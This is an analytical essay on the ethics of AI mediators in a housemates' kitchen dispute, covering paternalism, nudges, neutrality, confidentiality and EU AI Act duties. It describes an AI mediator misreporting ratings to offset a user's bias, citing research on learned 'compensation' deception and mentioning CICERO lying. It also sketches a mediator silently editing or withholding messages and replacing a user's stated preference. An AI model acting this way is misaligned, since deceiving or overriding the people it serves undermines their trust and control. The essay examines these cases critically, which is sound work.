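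An AI mediator can't physically stop people from doing things, so it will mostly interfere by affecting what they know when they decide. The broader definition in *Internal and External Paternalism* includes interference with a person's decision-making. Dworkin's third condition concerns the beliefs of whoever interferes. An AI system may not have beliefs, but we can apply the condition to the purpose that a developer or a household gave it.

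### Five things a mediator might do

Amina types, "You put pig in my pan again and I feel sick." The mediator softens this and sends Eva, "Amina would prefer you to use another pan." If Eva thinks these are Amina's own words, the mediator has misled her about how serious the matter is. This is paternalistic if the aim was to spare Eva's feelings, and misleading but not paternalistic if the aim was to keep the house quiet. Amina has a complaint too, because the mediator weakened her protest without asking. If she had approved the new wording, she would have no complaint, but Eva still would unless she knew that an AI may have edited the messages she gets and accepted this.

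A mediator might also withhold information. Suppose it learns from the shopping receipts that last night's soup contained a stock cube with pork fat. Telling Amina would distress her and wouldn't undo the meal, so it tells everyone except her to buy another brand. This is clearly paternalistic, because she surely has a right to know what she has eaten. It is less obvious that Eva has a right to know that Ben is thinking of moving out. Dworkin accepts that his definition may depend on moral judgments like these. Consent can settle some cases in advance. If Amina believes that eating pork unknowingly is no sin, she might ask the mediator not to tell her about past mistakes.

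A mediator that has more information than a person may act on what that person would want if they were better informed. Suppose Dev asks for an equal split of the food bill. The mediator works out that he would save £15 a month if everyone paid for what they ate, and it enters that as his preference instead of telling him. Dworkin recalls Mill's example of a man about to cross a damaged bridge. "Soft" paternalists would stop him to find out whether he knows about the damage, and let him cross if he does. The mediator could likewise hold up the deal while it shows Dev the figures. If Dev only wanted a low bill, entering the other option corrects a mistake about how to get one, but if he thinks friends should share equally, it replaces one of his values. He could let the mediator correct his arithmetic but not change his idea of fairness.

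A default rule applies unless somebody objects, as in "the common pot will be meat-free from Sunday unless we hear otherwise". Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein call such devices nudges, and call nudging people towards their own goals "libertarian paternalism". Dworkin thinks "benevolence" would describe it as well, because a nudge that leaves every option open may not interfere with anyone's liberty or autonomy. But defaults work partly because people tend to leave things as they are, and critics object to exploiting that tendency. The pot rule mainly benefits Ben, so even if it manipulates Clara, it doesn't do so for her own good. The mediator should tell her who proposed the default and why. Silence is weak evidence of consent, so the mediator should wait for an explicit yes when a rule affects a religious duty or a firm conviction.

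People also judge nudges by their aims. In experiments that Dworkin describes, respondents on the left mostly supported nudges when the example given had a liberal aim and opposed them when it had a conservative one, and respondents on the right did the reverse. If Ben shares the aim of an AI mediator's suggestion and Clara doesn't, he may find it helpful while she finds it manipulative.

Finally, Ben asks the mediator to tell Eva that cooking pork is killing for pleasure, and it refuses because the message would hurt her. Ben can still tell her in person, so the refusal restricts him very little. It would restrict him more in a system like the Habermas Machine, where participants never talk to each other. The refusal is paternalistic towards Eva if she would prefer to know what he thinks of her cooking, but it respects her choice if she has asked not to receive insults. Either way, the mediator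 should tell Ben that it hasn't sent the message, or he will think she read it and had nothing to say.

### Deception that a system learns

A system may mislead people even if nobody instructs it to. In *AI, Pluralism, and (Social) Compensation*, Swaminathan and Danks (2024) argue that giving each person an AI that adapts to their values creates a problem when an outside measure decides whether the person and the AI have succeeded. In their example, a doctor works with a diagnostic system whose goal is accuracy, but she also wants to perform interesting operations, so she judges patients to be sicker than they are. A system rewarded for accurate final diagnoses will learn to describe these patients as healthier than they are to offset her bias, which Swaminathan and Danks call compensation.

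Suppose a mediator is rewarded when Eva takes Amina's objections as seriously as Amina does. One objection matters 6 out of 10 to Amina, but Eva always subtracts two points from whatever rating the mediator reports. She would treat a reported 6 as a 4, so the mediator gets its full reward by reporting an 8, which she treats as a 6.

In the formal argument, too, a system that maximises its reward will change its action if the one that brings the highest reward with an ideal partner doesn't do so with the actual partner. Developers could let the system learn the person's real goal and serve that instead. Swaminathan and Danks expect it to learn the goal only roughly, so it would still compensate, but less.

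The paper calls compensation inevitable, but it requires an outside measure of success and a system that is free to misreport. The paper contains no experiment, though it mentions a robot hand that learned to look as if it were grasping a ball, and CICERO, Meta's program for the strategy game Diplomacy, which lied to its allies. These cases show that trained systems can deceive, but neither system was correcting for a partner's values. An appendix describes a game in which deception is supposed to be part of a stable strategy, but the solution includes a probability of 59/37, which is impossible because it exceeds 1.

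Compensating for the doctor isn't paternalism, because it benefits her patients. Swaminathan and Danks therefore offer their own test, under which even hidden compensation is permissible if five conditions hold:

- There is good evidence that the person's values harm someone.
- A reasonable person in the harmed party's position would consent if they knew in advance.
- The outside goal is realistic and has much more moral weight than the person's own.
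- The system compensates no more than necessary.
- It actively limits any bad effects.

They add that deception is wrong if something else would work.

This test suits medical decisions better than disputes between housemates. Only the harmed party's consent counts, so what Amina would agree to could justify deceiving Eva, although a mediator is supposed to serve both. The mediator would also have to decide that one housemate's goal matters much more than another's, which it has no authority to do. An alternative to deception might well work, such as telling Eva that she seems to discount what Amina says.

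The deception could also backfire. If Eva notices that the 8s are really 6s, she may start subtracting four points, and the mediator will have to report a 10. Swaminathan and Danks warn of such loops, and of people rejecting a system once they discover what it has been doing. The housemates could reduce the risk by not rewarding a mediator for quiet weeks or signed agreements.

### What human mediators promise

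Human mediators face similar temptations, and their professional bodies have written rules about them. The best-known rules in the United States are the Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators (2005), which the American Arbitration Association, the American Bar Association and the Association for Conflict Resolution adopted.

The first standard is self-determination, meaning that the parties make free and informed choices about both the process and the outcome. Mediators must not undermine this to raise their settlement rate, and their fees should not depend on the result. Software can easily let the parties refuse every proposal, but training a system with rewards for agreements gives it an incentive much like a fee that depends on the result. The experiment in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* paid its human mediators a bonus of $1.50 to $3 only if the two sides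 made a deal. That is reasonable in a study of joint gains, but the Model Standards advise professionals against it.

Impartiality means freedom from favouritism, bias or prejudice, and a mediator who can't be impartial must withdraw. An AI has no personal ties to the housemates, but it may favour certain ways of speaking or thinking, and nobody can rely on it to notice this and withdraw. Hale and Gratch warn that language models may take an overly Western view of disputes between cultures. Human mediators have unconscious biases too, as the legal scholar Carol Izumi argued in 2010, but people can test software repeatedly. The housemates could swap Amina's and Clara's names in a transcript, run each version 20 times and see whether the advice changed.

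Confidentiality means that a mediator may not reveal what someone said in private, even indirectly, without permission. If Dev has said in private that he would pay £20 for a quiet life, and the mediator keeps proposing exactly £20, Eva will guess his limit. This can happen with any mediator, but with an AI, the company that runs it may also keep the conversation. People may also have less legal protection when the mediator is an AI. The Uniform Mediation Act, which several American states have adopted, keeps much of what people say in mediation out of court, but it defines a mediator as an individual, so it may not cover what people tell a program. Confidentiality is therefore the hardest of the three standards for an AI to meet, because it depends on a company and a legal system that the housemates don't control.

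### Three kinds of neutrality

Hale and Gratch told their AI mediator to act "neutral", but the word has several meanings. Political philosophers, including John Rawls and Will Kymlicka, have distinguished these meanings in debates about whether a state can be neutral between its citizens' ways of life.

A neutral procedure treats everyone alike, for example by giving each housemate 200 words and one vote. A neutral effect makes nobody's way of life harder to follow than anyone else's. A neutral justification for a rule doesn't assume that one person's moral framework is better than another's.

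A mediator can be neutral in its procedure, its effects or its justification without being neutral in the other two. A fair vote to let everyone use every pan is neutral in procedure, but not in its effect on Amina. A proposal to share one set of pans because the cupboard is small has a neutral justification, but the same effect on her. A proposal to keep separate pans because God forbids pork might affect everyone fairly equally, but only Amina accepts the reason. Making the effects more equal can also require an unequal procedure, such as giving Amina more time than the others if she finds it hard to write in English.

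Rawls thought that no state could be neutral in its effects, because any set of institutions helps some ways of life to flourish more than others. Kitchen rules also favor some ways of life, so even a mediator that follows a neutral procedure and looks for neutral reasons should tell people what they would give up under each proposal. Ben may still dispute its neutrality, because a mediator that weighs the interests of five housemates and ignores the pig's has already taken a side on the question he cares about most.

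### Who controls the mediator?

Whoever writes the instructions decides much of this in advance. Hale and Gratch listed the reasons for their mediators to step in, and one was that a party was making "unreasonable demands". They also set the rating above which the AI would intervene, choosing a cut-off that had produced more interventions in earlier tests in disputes that ended without a deal. In the kitchen, a lot depends on whether demanding your own pan is unreasonable. If Dev set up the mediator and told it to discourage extra spending, Amina would start at a disadvantage that she couldn't see. All five should be able to read the instructions, though they still couldn't inspect how the developer trained the AI. Tessler and colleagues leave open who should train and run such systems.

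Whoever pays for the mediator may also influence it. A landlord who paid for it might want quiet tenants more than fair terms. A shop that hires a mediation service for complaints can switch to another if its customers win too often. If the five people sharing the kitchen split the cost equally, they would avoid this problem, though the company selling the service would still have its own interests.

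If the account is in Dev's name, he may be able to read everything the others have typed. Each housemate needs a separate login, and they should all know what the company stores, for how long, and whether it trains its models on their conversations.

People also need a way to contest a summary. Before the mediator tells the others that Amina "prefers" separate pans, it should show her that sentence next to her own words. If she only notices the mistake later, her correction should go to everyone who read the summary. Tessler and colleagues suggest that a system could request more information from people when it is unsure how they would rank the options. But it wouldn't do so if it was confident in a misreading, so Amina must be able to object without being asked.

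A mediator that serves its parties can help them harm people outside the agreement. Forethought worried that coordination tools could help companies fix prices. In 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, alleging that landlords reduced competition by giving the company's software confidential data and getting back recommended rents. RealPage denied wrongdoing and agreed to settle in 2025. Companies can also keep prices high without any agreement, by watching and matching each other's prices. Mondaq's *New EU Guidelines On Abusive Exclusionary Conduct* reports that the European Commission expects algorithms to make this tacit coordination easier. Neither example involves an AI mediator. But if rival landlords told a trusted system in confidence what rents they would accept, and it suggested terms that suited them all, the five housemates would pay higher rent because of an agreement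 they had no part in.

### What the EU's rules cover

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties, such as testing, documentation and human oversight, on systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that help courts interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case, and systems used "in a similar way" in alternative dispute resolution (settling disputes out of court). Wolters Kluwer's *We Still Need to Talk About the EU AI Act* (2026) explains that, according to the Act's introductory text, the out-of-court systems are included when the outcome has legal effects for the parties.

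According to Wolters Kluwer, the European Commission's May 2026 draft guidelines on high-risk AI systems count both arbitration and mediation as alternative dispute resolution. AI used in arbitration will usually qualify as high-risk because the arbitrator's award is binding. AI used in mediation typically will not, because the outcome does not in itself bind anyone, though this depends on each country's law. Where the outcome is binding, a system that drafts a decision is high-risk even if a person has the final say. Systems that only transcribe hearings or organise documents are not high-risk, nor are those that a party uses to prepare their own case.

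After a delay, the high-risk duties apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027, the date given in the timeline of the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

These duties almost certainly wouldn't apply to the kitchen mediator, since it doesn't apply the law and its proposals aren't binding. They might not apply to a mediator that advised a million families either, although it could have far more influence than one arbitrator. EU law also lets people ask for a written mediation agreement to be made enforceable, and it is less clear whether the duties apply when that happens.

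According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency* (2026), providers have had to make sure since 2 August 2026 that people know when they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. A business that uses AI to judge callers' moods from their voices must tell them. Tools that only assist a human representative who delivers the final response are exempt. By the same reasoning, Eva might not be told that an AI had softened Amina's message before Amina sent it.

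### Is ordinary conversation any fairer?

Defenders of AI mediation can reply that conversation without it isn't neutral either. Clara wins arguments because she talks well, and Dev gets his way because his name is on the lease. The political scientist Lynn Sanders argued in 1997 that in public deliberation, people who already have status are more likely to speak and be heard. In an experiment published in 2012, Christopher Karpowitz, Tali Mendelberg and Lee Shaker asked groups of five to decide how to distribute money. Women spoke less than their share when they were in the minority and the group decided by majority vote, but that gap disappeared when the decision had to be unanimous.

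Defenders of AI mediation are right to compare it with real conversations rather than ideal ones. Software may also do some of a mediator's tasks as well as people do. Tessler and colleagues cite a study in which participants rated online discussions with an automated moderator as highly on several measures as those with a human one. They also suggest that an AI could coach people who struggle to put their views into words, though they warn that one-to-one coaching builds rapport, which increases the risk of manipulation.

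But everyone at the table can hear Clara interrupting, whereas a bias in a summary is hard to notice. Clara also dominates discussions in only one house, while a flaw in a popular model could disadvantage the same kind of person in every house that uses it. And a mediator doesn't change whose name is on the lease. The 2012 experiment suggests that the housemates could first try the simpler remedy of requiring unanimous decisions, although this would also let Dev block any change.

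### Which safeguards have evidence behind them?

The best-supported safeguard is to let people approve every change to their own messages. Writers could do this in Argyle and colleagues' chats about gun control, where the assistant improved the conversation for their partners without any sign that it swayed opinions.

In a study of end-of-life care that Dworkin cites, a default had just as much effect when people knew that the researchers had chosen it because defaults usually work. A mediator may therefore lose little by disclosing its defaults. But the same result means that disclosure doesn't free people from a default's influence, so the mediator should ask for an active choice on anything important.

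A second AI could check the mediator's summaries. Tessler and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which criticisms written by a model helped people find more flaws in summaries. That study didn't test summaries of quarrels, and two models with similar training might make the same mistake, so Amina would still need to read the summary herself.

Another proposal is to keep a human mediator in charge and have the AI write drafts for that person to edit. Hale and Gratch describe an earlier study of theirs in which human mediators got better outcomes when their behaviour was closer to what a language model later suggested. This is only a correlation, and it doesn't show that a human mediator would catch the model's errors.

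Li and colleagues' comparison of languages indirectly supports outside testing, because it revealed differences that would not have shown up in a single conversation. No mediation experiment has tested separate logins, short storage periods or equal payments, so the case for them rests on common sense about incentives.

These safeguards all work better if people can refuse without losing much. The sellers in Hale and Gratch's refund dispute had little to lose by walking away, but Amina might have to look for a new home. The housemates could make it easier for her to refuse by agreeing, before the mediation starts, that she keeps a pan of her own if the talks fail.
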